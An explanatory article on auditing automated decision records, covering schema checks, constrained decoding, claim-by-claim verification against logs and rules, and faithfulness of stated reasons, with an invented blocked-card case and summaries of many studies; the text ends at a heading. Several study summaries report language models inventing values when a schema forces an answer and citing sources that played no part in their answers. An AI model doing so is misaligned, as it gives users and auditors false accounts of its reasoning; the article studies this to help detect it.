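# Checking whether an automated decision's stated reasons are supported by the data

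## What a decision record says, and the five ways it can be wrong

An automated decision system is software that settles individual cases without a person deciding each one. For example, fraud engines block card payments, lenders' scoring models refuse loans, alarm systems alert plant operators, and security tools close alerts that no analyst ever opens. Such systems commonly store a record of each decision, often with a reason. A customer who complains, the employee who handles the complaint and an auditor a year later all depend on that record, because little else remains of the decision by then.

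A *decision record* is the stored account of one decision. It holds the outcome, the stated reason, the inputs, the version of the rule or model, and the time. The *stated reason* is whatever the system outputs as the justification. It can be a short standard label (a *reason code*, such as "too many recent payments"), a list of factors, or a text. Most stated reasons contain several *claims*. A claim is the smallest part of a reason that can be true or false on its own, so "Five payments, device three hours old" contains two. Checking a claim requires an *evidence item*, which is an identified piece of recorded data to compare it with.

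Software can easily confirm that a reason is present, well formed and linked to a source. Confirming that the reason is true requires several other checks.

### The fields of a record

Stripe's *The Charge object* documents the record that Stripe, a payment processor, keeps for each charge. The record has an identifier, an amount, a currency, a creation time and an "outcome" block with details about "whether the payment was accepted, and why". An example in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* shows that block for a payment that Stripe refused. The type is "blocked", the reason is "highest_risk_level", the risk score is 92, and the message to the merchant is "Stripe blocked this charge as too risky." By default Stripe treats every score of 75 or above as high risk, so the reason, the level and the message all restate the score. The block contains no claim about the payment itself that a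 merchant could look up and find false. Merchants have to look for such claims in a separate display of risk insights.

Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, proposes a much fuller layout, meant to serve rule engines and models alike. It has six groups of fields:

- the inputs, each with its source and version;
- the logic, meaning the rules that the engine evaluated, or the model's identifier, prediction and confidence;
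- the other systems that took part;
- indicators of the decision's quality, such as confidence scores, the level of risk and the completeness of the input data;
- any human override;
- the timing, with a cryptographic chain that exposes later tampering.

Only ten fields are compulsory in every record: the schema version, the decision's identifier and type, the kind of logic, the output, whether a human overrode it, a timestamp, a sequence number, the chain, and a label for how complete the record is. None of these holds an input or a reason, so a record can satisfy the schema and still give a checker nothing to check. The rule path and the model details are compulsory only in the two fuller grades of record, because fuller records take more space and time. Solozobov estimates 200 to 500 bytes for the lightest record and 5 to 20 kilobytes for the fullest.

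To protect privacy, Solozobov recommends storing personal data as hashes, which are fixed-length fingerprints computed from the original values. An auditor can check whether a known value matches its hash but cannot recover the value from the hash alone, so somebody must keep the original elsewhere.

### A fired rule, a list of factors, a written text

The simplest stated reason is a rule that fired. The case met the rule's written conditions, and the record names the rule. Stripe's *Charges now specify the ID for the rule blocking a transaction* (2017) announced that charge records would carry the rule's identifier instead of a copy of the entire rule. A reader must now look up the rule, and the text they find may differ from the text that fired unless someone has kept the old versions. Solozobov's schema addresses this by storing a version number beside each rule identifier. Stripe also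 stops evaluating rules once a payment matches a block rule, so the record names one rule that was enough to block the payment, but other rules might also have blocked it.

A scoring model has no written conditions to cite as reasons. It computes a number from many inputs (Stripe's fraud models use hundreds), and the system lists a few of those inputs as the reasons. According to Solozobov, the record of a model's decision covers the inputs and the output, but not how the model got from one to the other. The list of factors is therefore a statement about the model that requires a further calculation, which can be wrong. The recorded score can also differ from the one the model computed, because Stripe alters the reported risk score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform.

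Language models can write the reason out as prose, which holds more claims than a code does, and fluent sentences don't show which claims have data behind them. In *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, Moghaddam (2026) addresses this by having the language model draft a graph in which claims, rules and pieces of evidence are separate items. A deterministic validator then rejects any claim that has neither a link to evidence from an authorised source nor a label marking it as an assumption for a human to approve. The evidence test doesn't check whether the linked evidence supports the claim, so it accepts a claim of five payments linked to a log of three. Moghaddam therefore overstates what the validator does in describing it as keeping unsupported claims out of the record, and concedes elsewhere in the paper that linking a claim to a source does not guarantee that the claim is correct.

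### A blocked card

In this invented case, a bank's fraud engine blocks a card when more than four payments come within ten minutes from a device that first appeared less than 24 hours ago. One evening it blocks a card, and the record gives the reason as "five payments, device three hours old". The log for those ten minutes holds five authorisation messages, but two are retries that the shop's terminal software sent after a timeout, so the customer made three payments. The device is a phone that she has owned and used with the bank for 14 months. She deleted and reinstalled the bank's app that afternoon, which gave the phone a new identifier.

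Everything in the case is ordinary. PayPal's *Risk Threshold Rules* lets merchants build nearly the same kind of rule from a field to watch, a threshold, and a time window of up to 178 minutes. On an iPhone, the identifier Apple gives an app's vendor changes when the user deletes all of that vendor's apps and then reinstalls one.

### Five questions about the same record

**Form.** A *form check* tests whether the record parses, has the required fields with the right types, and contains only references that resolve. It usually uses a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the layout. The blocked-card record passes because the count is a whole number, the rule identifier leads to a rule, and the links lead to five existing log entries.

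**Factual support.** A claim has factual support if it matches the recorded data. The device-age claim does, because the identifier first appears in the engine's device table three hours before the block. The count claim does not, because the log shows three payments and two repeats. The count claim is therefore a *grounding failure*, a reason that passes the form check but lacks factual support.

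Whether the stated count is correct depends on what "payment" means. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists separate hourly counters for the charges on a card and for its "transactions", which also include attempts to save the card for later use. PaynetEasy, a payment platform, includes abandoned attempts in the count for its velocity rules (rules about how often something happens in a period), although some of those attempts never appear in the payment list. A checker who recounts from that list could wrongly conclude that the engine's count is too high. The checker needs the engine's definition of what it counts, and a log detailed enough to apply that definition.

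*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a formal account of when a system may rely on a message, gives an example of a lost distinction. An app for passport renewals stores a clear scan and a blurred scan as the same thumbnail, so the thumbnail alone cannot support the claim that the digits on the scan are readable. Similarly, if the bank's log had not marked retries, nobody could have told whether there were three payments or five.

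**Rule sufficiency.** The supported facts must be enough, under the governing rule, to justify the decision. The fact check comes first because unsupported facts can make a decision look right. The stated five payments in three hours would justify the block, since the rule requires more than four in less than 24 hours, but the data support only three payments, which is too few.

Sufficiency can also fail when every claim is sound. If the log in the invented case held four genuine payments and the record read "four payments, device three hours old", both claims would have support, but the block would still be wrong because the rule requires more than four. The original wording also leaves out the rule's ten-minute window. Five genuine payments spread over three hours would make "five payments, device three hours old" true without meeting the rule.

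Stated reasons are **faithful** if the decision really depended on them. Suppose the bank's engine adds one to its counter for every authorisation message. If the two retries are removed from its input, the counter stops at three and the card goes through. So the count of five did cause the block, and the stated reason is faithful even though it is false.

Conversely, a stated reason can be true and sufficient but have nothing to do with the decision. Suppose an employee had put the card on a block list that morning, and the engine attaches the velocity rule's text to every block by default. If the customer then made five real payments in ten minutes from a phone she had bought that day, her payments would meet the rule's conditions, but the engine would have blocked the card because it was on the list.

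Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied this second pattern in language models that answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer. Comparing the answer with the document can't reveal this, because a model that had used the document would have produced the same output. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way. That figure is the top of the range for one experiment on question answering, so it can't be taken as a rate for fraud engines, but it shows that the pattern can be common.

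Papers define "faithfulness" differently. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when the document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), on an AI agent for sustainable finance, uses the same three conditions but calls them existence, support and causality. They correspond to form, factual support and faithfulness, except that Wallat and colleagues' definition of faithfulness includes support, so a false reason can never count as faithful. For decision records, it is better to treat factual support and faithfulness separately, because failures of each need different repairs. A false but faithful reason suggests a fault in the engine's counter, while a true but unfaithful one suggests a fault in whatever writes the reasons. In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (2024), faithfulness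 metrics measure whether a text is consistent with its source, which is factual support rather than faithfulness as used here.

**Data validity** is whether the recorded data are true of the world, not merely consistent with one another. The device table is right about the identifier but wrong about the phone. The record, the table and the log all agree, so comparing the fraud engine's own data won't reveal the error. Somebody has to check an outside source, such as the customer's login history, or ask the customer.

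Alglave and Cousot note that a pointer to a source can show that a system retrieved or cited the source, but not that the source was current, complete or correctly interpreted. Their framework relies on the application to supply the accepted knowledge of the domain and does not verify it. They also show that valid data can expire. In their main example, an agent checks a passport application and finds it ready, and the applicant then edits a required field. The old result stays in the agent's context and is still true of the earlier draft, but that draft has been replaced.

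In the bank's case, correcting either error would have let the payment through, since three payments do not exceed four and 14 months is more than 24 hours. A reviewer could therefore easily stop too early. Fixing only the counter gives this customer the right answer, but the device fault remains and will affect the next customer who reinstalls the app and actually makes five quick purchases.

Some checks depend on others, but passing one never counts as passing another. The rule sufficiency check uses facts from the factual support check, and a record too malformed to read cannot go on to any other check.

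| Question | What the checker compares | Data needed | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The record with its required structure | The record, its schema, and the items it refers to | That any claim in it is true |
| Factual support | Each claim with the recorded data | The logs and tables as they stood at the decision, and the definition of each thing counted | That the facts justify the decision, that they drove it, and that the data are true of the world |
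| Rule sufficiency | The supported facts with the rule's conditions | The supported facts and the version of the rule then in force | That the system decided on those facts, and that the data behind them are true of the world |
| Faithfulness | The stated reasons with what the decision depended on | The system itself or a replica, with inputs that the checker can change | That the reasons are true, or good enough under the rule |
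| Data validity | The recorded data with the world | A source independent of the system's own records | That the stated reason reports the data correctly, meets the rule, or drove the decision |

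## Checking the form of the record, and what a pass proves

A form check takes four steps, and none of them needs any knowledge of payments.

### Parsing, schema, references, hashes

Many systems store records as JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a named key. Parsing turns the text into those keys and values. It fails if a bracket is missing, for example because the record broke off halfway.

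JSON Schema is a standard language for describing what a parsed record must contain. A schema for the blocked-card record could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["outcome", "reason_code", "payment_count", "rule_id", "evidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "properties": {
    "outcome": {"enum": ["allowed", "blocked"]},
    "reason_code": {"enum": ["too_many_payments", "card_on_block_list", "high_score"]},
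    "payment_count": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 0},
    "rule_id": {"type": "string"},
    "evidence": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}, "minItems": 1}
  }
}
```

Every key under "required" must be present, and the next line rejects any key not in the schema. An "enum" lists the only allowed values, here the bank's outcomes and reason codes. A count written as the word "five", a count of −2, and an undefined reason code all fail. A count of 5 passes, but so would 3 or 5,000.

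The schema can require the evidence to be a list of text identifiers, but it can't look them up. A separate program has to fetch the rule and each log entry, and reject the record if any of them is missing. The program can also compare parts of the record with each other, such as the count with the number of linked entries. The blocked-card record passes that comparison too, because the retries are among its five links.

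An identifier can still resolve after somebody has altered the thing it points to. To detect such changes, the system stores a content hash of each piece of evidence when it writes the record, and the checker later recalculates it. Changing a single character of a log gives a different hash, so a match shows that the log hasn't changed since the system stored the hash, as long as nobody could replace both the log and the hash. In the bank's case, the log, including the retries, would match its stored hash.

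### Forcing a language model to fit the schema

When a language model writes the record, software can enforce the schema during the writing. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it knows. Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break the schema and rescales the rest. In the notation of Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, slightly simplified, the new probability of a permitted token *s* is

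*P*′(*s*) = *P*(*s*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the total probability that the model gave to all permitted tokens at that step. Blocked tokens get zero.

Suppose the model reaches the payment count and gives a probability of 0.5 to the word "five", 0.3 to the digit 5 and 0.2 to the digit 3. The schema requires an integer, so the software blocks the word, and *Z* is 0.5. Dividing by *Z* raises the probability of the digit 5 to 0.6 and that of the digit 3 to 0.4. The true count is three, but the masking has doubled the probability of both digits. Over a whole record, the masking can change which complete record is the most likely, because *Z* differs between steps and between possible records, but the calculation still doesn't use the payment log.

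OpenAI offers this as a feature called Structured Outputs. In its documentation, OpenAI promises that the model won't omit a required key or invent a value outside an enum, and advertises "no need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". But according to the same documentation, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit, and the feature supports only part of JSON Schema. A system that stores these outputs as decision records therefore still needs its own form check.

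Researchers disagree about whether the constraint makes a model's answers worse. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that it often reduces correctness on tasks that need reasoning, and proposes letting the model write a free draft before it fills in the structure. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema takes away the room small models need for intermediate steps, and warns of a "wrong answer, valid schema". Nguyen and colleagues reply that most of the reported losses come from comparing different prompts and output formats. They prove that if the schema permits the correct answer, masking can't make that answer less likely, since it only divides the answer's probability by numbers no greater than one. Their experiments on eleven open models are consistent with this. But the proof holds the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed, and they concede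 that constraining the reasoning itself can help or hurt, which narrows the disagreement.

The proof also requires the schema to permit the correct answer, and even a careful designer can break that condition by accident. The bank's rule needs more than four payments, so the designer might set a minimum count of 5 for any record with the code "too_many_payments". In a validator that runs afterwards, this minimum is useful because it rejects a record with a count of 3. But if the same schema controls the decoding and the log shows three payments, a model that has already written the code cannot write 3. It has to write 5 or more, so the record passes with the wrong count.

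### When the schema has no place for "unknown"

A schema can also leave a model no way to answer that the data are missing. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave thirteen language models questions that the input could not answer, and changed only the output format. In one set, the models had to describe the reaction to social-media posts, given each post and its number of likes and replies but no text from any reply. GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 trials when a schema required a sentiment from a fixed list. When Usman added "insufficient_evidence" to the permitted values, it never made one up.

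Usman also used support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment, a required code, in 20 of 20 trials. It never invented a customer quote, because that field was free text and the model could write that no quote was available. Like the sentiment code, a reason code comes from a closed list, so a model that has to supply one cannot express doubt there.

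Offering an escape value doesn't solve the problem for every model. The nine open-weight models in the study (models that anyone can download and run) still made up answers in 60% to 100% of trials even when they could choose it. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required fields in all 40 trials of the social-media task and explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. A form check would reject that output and accept the invented answers. Usman designed every case to lack the evidence, so the rates measure how models behave when data are missing, not how often data are missing in practice. When the input included the call's transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly.

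Some of the pressure to fill every field comes from the tools. When OpenAI launched its feature in August 2024, the software developer Willison noted that a schema had to list every key as required. A designer could still allow an empty value, but had to remember to do so. A prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extraction from images, explicitly tells the model to fill a missing text field with "#" characters and a missing enum field with the first value on the list, unless the schema names a default. A reviewer will notice a row of "#" characters, but the first value on the list looks like any other code. Under the schema above, this rule would record every blocked payment without a known reason as "too_many_payments".

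### How often valid records hold wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models' output had the correct form with how often its values were correct. It tested 21 models on 5,000 records drawn from text, 209 from scanned documents and 115 from recorded meetings. Each record combined a source, a question, a JSON schema and a correct answer that people had reviewed against the source. The models received the scans and recordings as text, so their mistakes could not be explained by weak image or audio processing on their part.

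On the text records, 16 of the 21 models matched the schema more than 97% of the time, and those 16 got between 75.4% and 83.0% of the values exactly right. Singh and colleagues give the range for models above 97% as 69.3% to 83.0%, but the 69.3% belongs to GPT-OSS-20B, which matched the schema only 85.8% of the time. They also score every value as wrong when an output fails the schema, so schema failures explain part of that model's low score. Dividing 69.3% by 85.8% gives roughly 81% for the outputs that passed, which is in line with the other models.

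Small error rates per value add up over a record. GPT-5.4 matched the schema in 99.97% of the text cases but got the whole record right in fewer than half. Accuracy was also lower on harder sources, with the best model getting 67.2% of values right on scanned documents and 23.7% on meetings. In one product meeting, the speakers set the target age at "15 to 35 years" and a model recorded "25 to 35".

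The scoring is strict, so these figures overstate the number of harmful errors. "United States" counts as wrong where the answer is "American", and so do correct list items in the wrong order. With a more lenient score that gives credit for shared words, the best model on text reaches 0.887, which still leaves errors that the schema check cannot detect. Enforcing the schema made little difference to the accuracy of the values. Singh and colleagues tried it only on the meeting records, where accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points across three models.

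*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested more models and found a larger effect, in the wrong direction. It had 22 open models, with GPT-4o for reference, turn 995 synthetic emails into JSON. Enforcing the schema as well as describing it in the prompt cut outright failures from 1,597 to 18 but raised mistakes (wrong values and extra keys) from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of the rise comes from the counting, because an unreadable output has no values to count as wrong. But the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model had almost no unreadable outputs to begin with, and its perfect records still fell from 433 to 364, so the counting can't explain all of it. The models are older, but the result matters to anyone who sees a falling error count, because enforcement replaced failures that software could detect with mistakes that it couldn't.

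The model output in *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) is closer to a decision record because it includes a decision. Li's test, OrderBench, consists of 300 restaurant orders in ten categories, written for a menu of seven items. The model has to accept each order, ask for clarification or reject it for safety, and list the items. Four open models processed every order twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it, for a total of 2,400 calls. Li counts a result as correct only if the decision, the items and the customer's restrictions all match the answer key. An unsafe acceptance is one where the order conflicts with an allergy or diet, or includes something the restaurant doesn't offer.

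| Model | Matches schema (%), prompt only → enforced | Fully correct (%), prompt only → enforced | Unsafe acceptance (%), prompt only → enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 → 100 | 83.0 → 81.3 | 0.3 → 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7 → 100 | 31.7 → 36.0 | 13.3 → 8.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100 → 100 | 31.3 → 30.7 | 15.0 → 14.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7 → 100 | 0.0 → 2.0 | 45.0 → 41.7 |

With the schema enforced, Gemma-2-2B produced valid JSON for every order and accepted 41.7% of them unsafely. One of those orders came from a customer who mentioned a peanut allergy and asked for satay noodles. GPT-OSS 120B, the strongest of the four models, accepted no unsafe orders in that mode but got nearly one in five orders wrong.

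A stricter schema would have prevented some of these errors. Qwen3 accepted pineapple as an addition to a burger, which a list of permitted additions for each item would have ruled out. Another customer wanted two vegan bowls, "only one with avocado", and Qwen3 recorded both with avocado. No such list would have caught that error, because two bowls with avocado is a valid order.

OrderBench is synthetic and consists of single messages, and Li tried one prompt with one provider. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so 41.7% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for a current system. Still, the results show that 100% schema validity is not evidence of correct decisions, since all four models reached it but differed so much in their other results.

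### Validators that admit what they have not checked

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, built a validator for records of decisions that accountants make with a language model's help. It looks up every cited source, recomputes the source's hash, and requires a written decision on every claim the record marks as contested. They tested it on 33 invented records, two acceptable and 31 deliberately damaged. Some of the damaged records lacked a sign-off, some cited a source that didn't exist, and some cited a source that had changed since its hash was recorded. The validator gave the intended verdict on all 33. Because the same people wrote the validator and the damaged records, the test shows that the software works as they designed it to, but doesn't measure how many real errors it would catch.

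Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the checker "verifies presence and cross-references, not truth or professional adequacy." A record can label a claim "supported" when nothing supports it, and an attacker who controls both a document and its stored hash can make them match.

Huang and colleagues also found a real example of a wrong reference that looks right. Barclays' annual report for 2024 gives an allowance of £36 million for UK retail mortgages in "Stage 1", the category for loans whose credit risk has not risen significantly. They searched for that figure with a method that kept only pages containing the right value, year and unit. The top-ranked page showed £36 million for retail mortgages, but as the total of a different adjustment, and the Stage 1 amount in that table was £7 million. A check that the link works and that the number appears on the page would still pass.

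In response, they made each record name the exact table, row and column, which the validator compares with a separate catalogue of table cells. This catches a record that swaps one cell for another after the request. To show what the check still misses, they wrote a false record that passes. Its text is a request for the Stage 1 allowance, but its structured fields all point to the adjustment total. The record passes because the fields agree with each other and with the catalogue, and the validator doesn't interpret the text.

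A safer design states in the result that the content hasn't been assessed, because a plain "valid" could lead the next program or reader to treat it as checked. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) sets out a protocol for banks that want language-model agents to help test their credit models. Its structural inspection covers the schema, the identifiers and the hashed references to evidence, and then returns "semantic_status: not_assessed". Two people who didn't write the cases then judge the content. "Not assessed" is one of several results that a checker needs when the evidence for a verdict is incomplete.

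This problem occurred in Ahmadi Achachlouei's own work. An early version of the test software credited any structurally valid response as correct, and it passed all 15 of its own checks. In a later version, the program that should have detected a tampered case file silently repaired it. The protocol has so far run only on invented cases with scripted responses, not with a language-model agent, so its value lies in its design and in these documented mistakes.

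### What the form check catches, and why later checks need it

Form checks are still worth running, because they catch errors and take almost no computing time. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave five small models 14 tasks. Four of the five broke the schema in 7% to 21% of tasks without constraints, and none of them did with constrained decoding. Of the two tools tested, XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema, and Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average.

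On a receipt task, two models had written prices as text, such as "4.98" in quotation marks or "$4.98". Forcing them to write numbers raised their scores from zero to full marks, because they had read the prices correctly and only the type was wrong. The constraint didn't supply missing content, however. One model had to search the web and then send an email, but the schema required only one action, so a search alone passed. Another model included both actions, but the entire text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Chavan used only 14 handmade tasks, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast between wrong types and missing content is clear.

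Enforcing a record's form can also prevent some bad decisions. In Li's test, enforcing the schema cut Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe acceptances from 13.3% to 8.3%, a statistically significant difference.

Later checks depend on these properties. If a record stores the count as text, a program that checks whether it exceeds four may compare characters instead of numbers. "10" would then sort before "4", so ten payments would seem not to exceed the limit. If the rule identifier does not match any rule, nobody can test whether the facts were sufficient under the rule. If the log has changed since the decision, a recount tests the wrong data, so the checker should compare hashes before counting.

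Records that fail the form check also need to stay in the statistics. Ahmadi Achachlouei's protocol counts a missing or invalid output as having missed every fault it should have found. An earlier version left such outputs out. In one worked example, there are two faults to find, and the output for one of them is unreadable. The miss rate is zero if that output is left out and 50% if it is counted. A bank that checked only its readable records would make the same mistake, and its fraud engine would seem more accurate as it produced more unreadable records.

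## Comparing each stated reason with the recorded data and the rule

With a readable record and an unaltered log, a checker can test the reason itself. The procedure has six steps:

1. Split the reason into claims.
2. Decide what type of claim each one is.
3. Fetch the data as they stood when the system decided.
4. Recompute numbers from the raw records, and compare text claims with the text they rest on.
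5. Mark each claim supported, contradicted or undetermined.
6. Run the rule again on the supported claims alone.

### Claims and their types

The stated reason "five payments, device three hours old" gives only a count and an age, but the bank's rule also requires that the payments came from this card and this device within ten minutes. Any of these conditions can fail even when the count is right, so a checker should write them down as further claims and test each claim according to its type.

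| Type | Example from the bank | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Five payments | Recount from the log |
| Time or order | The payments came within ten minutes | Compare timestamps |
| Identity | All of them came from this card and this device | Match the identifiers |
| Category | The shop is a gambling site | Look up the stored code and what it meant on that date |
| Absence | No earlier payments from this device | Search a source that would contain them |
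| Judgement | The pattern is suspicious | Find the written criterion, then test the facts it needs |

Judgements are hard to test because people can agree on the data and still disagree on the claim. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) describes a system for judging sellers' appeals on an e-commerce platform, where one reviewer may treat an unclear match in a supplier registry as insufficient proof while another accepts it as reasonable confirmation. At the bank, "suspicious" can be tested if a policy defines it, for example as more than four payments in ten minutes. Without a definition, the checker can test the underlying facts but has to leave the judgement undetermined.

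Software can split a report into claims, though not always consistently. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave sixteen AI systems 750 cases from de-identified hospital records and had a language model split the resulting reports. The model split the same report differently when run again, but the share of supported claims changed by at most two percentage points.

That share can mislead because it gives every claim the same weight. A reason with nine correct details and a wrong payment count would score 90%, even though the block depends on the count. For a decision record, the checker needs a separate result for each claim that the rule uses.

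### The data as they stood at the decision

Suppose the customer rings the bank the next morning, and an employee links the phone's new identifier to its old one. A week later, a checker sees in the device table that the bank has known the phone for 14 months, and marks "device three hours old" as contradicted. But the table showed three hours on the evening of the block, so the claim had factual support even though the table was wrong about the phone. Because of the checker's mistake, engineers would try to repair the software that writes the reasons, when the fault is in how the bank recognises devices.

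To prevent this, the bank has to keep old rows instead of overwriting them, and store with each row both when the event happened and when the system recorded it. The checker can then leave out everything recorded after the decision. If the bank has overwritten the old values and kept no copy, nobody can tell which values the engine used, and the claim is undetermined.

A single event can also have several recorded times. In one of the 25 scenarios that Chatrath and colleagues used, the system has to determine whether a patient's kidneys were injured within 48 hours after a CT scan. Doctors order a scan before it takes place, so counting the 48 hours from the order instead of the scan can include the wrong blood tests. If the time of the scan can't be determined from the record, the correct answer is that the data are insufficient.

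### Recomputing the numbers

The recount has to start from the raw log, because the engine's own counter would return five and confirm its own mistake. For the blocked card, the query could be:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS messages,
       COUNT(DISTINCT payment_id) AS payments
FROM authorisation_log
WHERE card_id = :card
  AND device_id = :device
  AND event_time > :decided_at - INTERVAL '10 minutes'
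  AND event_time <= :decided_at
  AND recorded_time <= :decided_at;
```

The count is five messages and three payments, provided that each retry carries the original payment's identifier. This contradicts the claim of five payments, which counted messages instead. To check the device's age, the checker subtracts the time the device's identifier first appeared from the time of the decision. The result is three hours, which supports the claim about the device's age.

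Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SGDB*, used this kind of recomputation to check their software, which inspects photographs of products for logical anomalies, such as a missing bolt or a screw of the wrong length. An independent calculation reproduced 3,928 measurements cited in the software's records, with a largest error of 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. This confirms that the measurements follow from the objects the software located, but not that it located them correctly. The software reported one photograph of cookies as normal after finding no deviation in nine checks, although the dataset labels the photograph anomalous.

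Their design also prevents the language model that writes the report's sentences from misquoting measurements. The model receives only the outcome of each comparison, such as "exceeds the upper bound", and a separate program prints the measurements beside the text.

### Entailment checkers and language-model judges

Some claims rest on text, such as a note of a phone call. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. An entailment checker is a model trained on examples that each pair a passage with a claim, which people have labelled as entailed, contradicted or neither. Given a new pair, it computes a probability for each label. The labels correspond to supported, contradicted and undetermined.

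Suppose the bank's reason for a block is "customer reported the card stolen", and the call note reads "Customer asked how to block the card if it is ever stolen." The two share most of their important words, but the customer did not report a theft. The right label is "neither", and a checker that relied on shared words would wrongly pass the claim.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job as a judge, using instructions that describe the labels. It receives these with the claim and the cited evidence, then chooses a label. The instructions can add conditions that a standard entailment checker isn't designed to accept. In CliniCARE-Bench, the judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it could mark a claim as supported only if the cited evidence was about the right patient and hospital stay and matched the claim's timing.

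Chatrath and colleagues also had the judge grade 200 reports twice on whether they covered the required findings. The two sets of grades matched on 97.9% of 1,331 decisions. This measures consistency, and a consistent judge can still have a high error rate.

GPT-5.5 was also one of the sixteen systems tested. Chatrath and colleagues point out that it ranked only fourth for supported claims among the five systems that ran on Codex, OpenAI's agent software. But all five used OpenAI models and took the top five places overall, so this comparison doesn't rule out a preference for reports by related models. Chatrath and colleagues leave repeating the test with an independent judge to future work.

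### Three separate results for a citation

A reason that cites evidence can fail in three ways that need different repairs. Suppose the bank's record links to five log entries to support a count of five payments on a customer's card. If one entry doesn't exist, the link is broken. If two are payments her husband made with his own card on the same account, the software is matching payments to the wrong card. If all five concern her card but two are refunds, the engine is counting refunds as payments. A single "citation valid" field would not distinguish between these faults.

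In CliniCARE-Bench, between 98.5% and 100% of the patient and record identifiers in the systems' reports appeared in data that the system had retrieved, but the cited evidence supported 86.9% to 97.1% of claims. The second measure includes the check that the evidence concerns the right patient, so we can't tell from these figures how many claims failed that check. Most of the failures were claims that the judge couldn't verify from the cited evidence, which outnumbered contradicted claims by between three and five to one.

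The gap was much wider for citations of medical guidelines and other policies. At least 95.4% of each system's policy citations led to a real passage, but the passage supported the claim in only 46.7% to 81.4% of cases. The judges sometimes gave too little credit to near word-for-word citations, so the true support rates may be somewhat higher.

### Claims of absence

There is no log entry to cite for a claim such as "no earlier payments from this device". Its evidence item is a record of the search, listing the table, the identifier, the period, the time of the search and the empty result. Similarly, when Ji and colleagues' software finds no bolts where there should be two, its report gives the count, "0 observed / 2 required", rather than a region of the photograph.

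An empty result supports the claim only if the search would have found such a payment. A search can also come back empty because the identifier was mistyped or because the bank clears the log every year. The checker should confirm that the log covers the whole period, and run the same search for a payment known to be in it. Even then, the result applies only to what was searched. In the bank's case, searching for the phone's new identifier correctly finds nothing before that afternoon. This supports the claim that there were no earlier payments under that identifier, but the phone may have made payments under a previous one.

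Showing that a condition is absent can also require more data than showing that it is present. In the kidney scenario, one blood test can establish the injury if it shows a large enough rise in creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove). Ruling out the injury takes at least two tests within the 48 hours, because a single normal test could miss the peak.

Cases are hardest when nobody did the relevant test. One patient in CliniCARE-Bench had cirrhosis, fluid in the abdomen and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease. The record contained no sample of the fluid, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection in it, and the correct verdict was that data were lacking. Thirteen of the sixteen systems nevertheless gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them ruled out infection, treating the missing test as a negative one.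 GPT-5.6 Sol flagged that a likely cause needed investigation but still answered "No".

### When the evidence does not settle a claim

The systems in CliniCARE-Bench could choose between two undetermined verdicts, "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous". When one of these was correct, they answered yes or no in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases. They made the opposite error, declining to decide when the record settled the question, in 7.3% to 16.5%. A checker for decision records should also distinguish missing data from ambiguous data, because missing data can sometimes be fetched, while ambiguous data need someone with the authority to interpret them.

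For each factor in a decision, the appeals system built by Du and colleagues has to name an action that would verify it, such as comparing an invoice with a supplier registry, and then look for evidence in the case file. The evidence can match completely, match partly or be missing, and only a complete match counts as verified. If a critical action has no evidence, the system returns "Request More Information" and specifies what it needs.

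In an offline test, a language model alone agreed with senior reviewers in 70.8% of cases. Adding the actions and the option to request information raised this to 87.5%, and the full system, which also draws on past cases, reached 95.8%. Judging by the paper's totals, the test set had only about 25 cases, so each case is worth about four percentage points. Some of the gain comes from the scoring, since a request for information could count as correct and the language model alone couldn't make one.

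In live use, the system agreed with the reviewers on 132 of 136 cases (97.1%), although the abstract gives 96.3%. Du and colleagues say the disagreements arose because the reviewers had internal tools the system lacked, so the system was right to ask for more information. Their precision and recall figures fit that explanation for three of the four cases, in which the system requested information and the reviewer rejected the appeal. In the fourth, the system rejected an appeal that the reviewer approved.

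### Correct verdicts without the evidence for them

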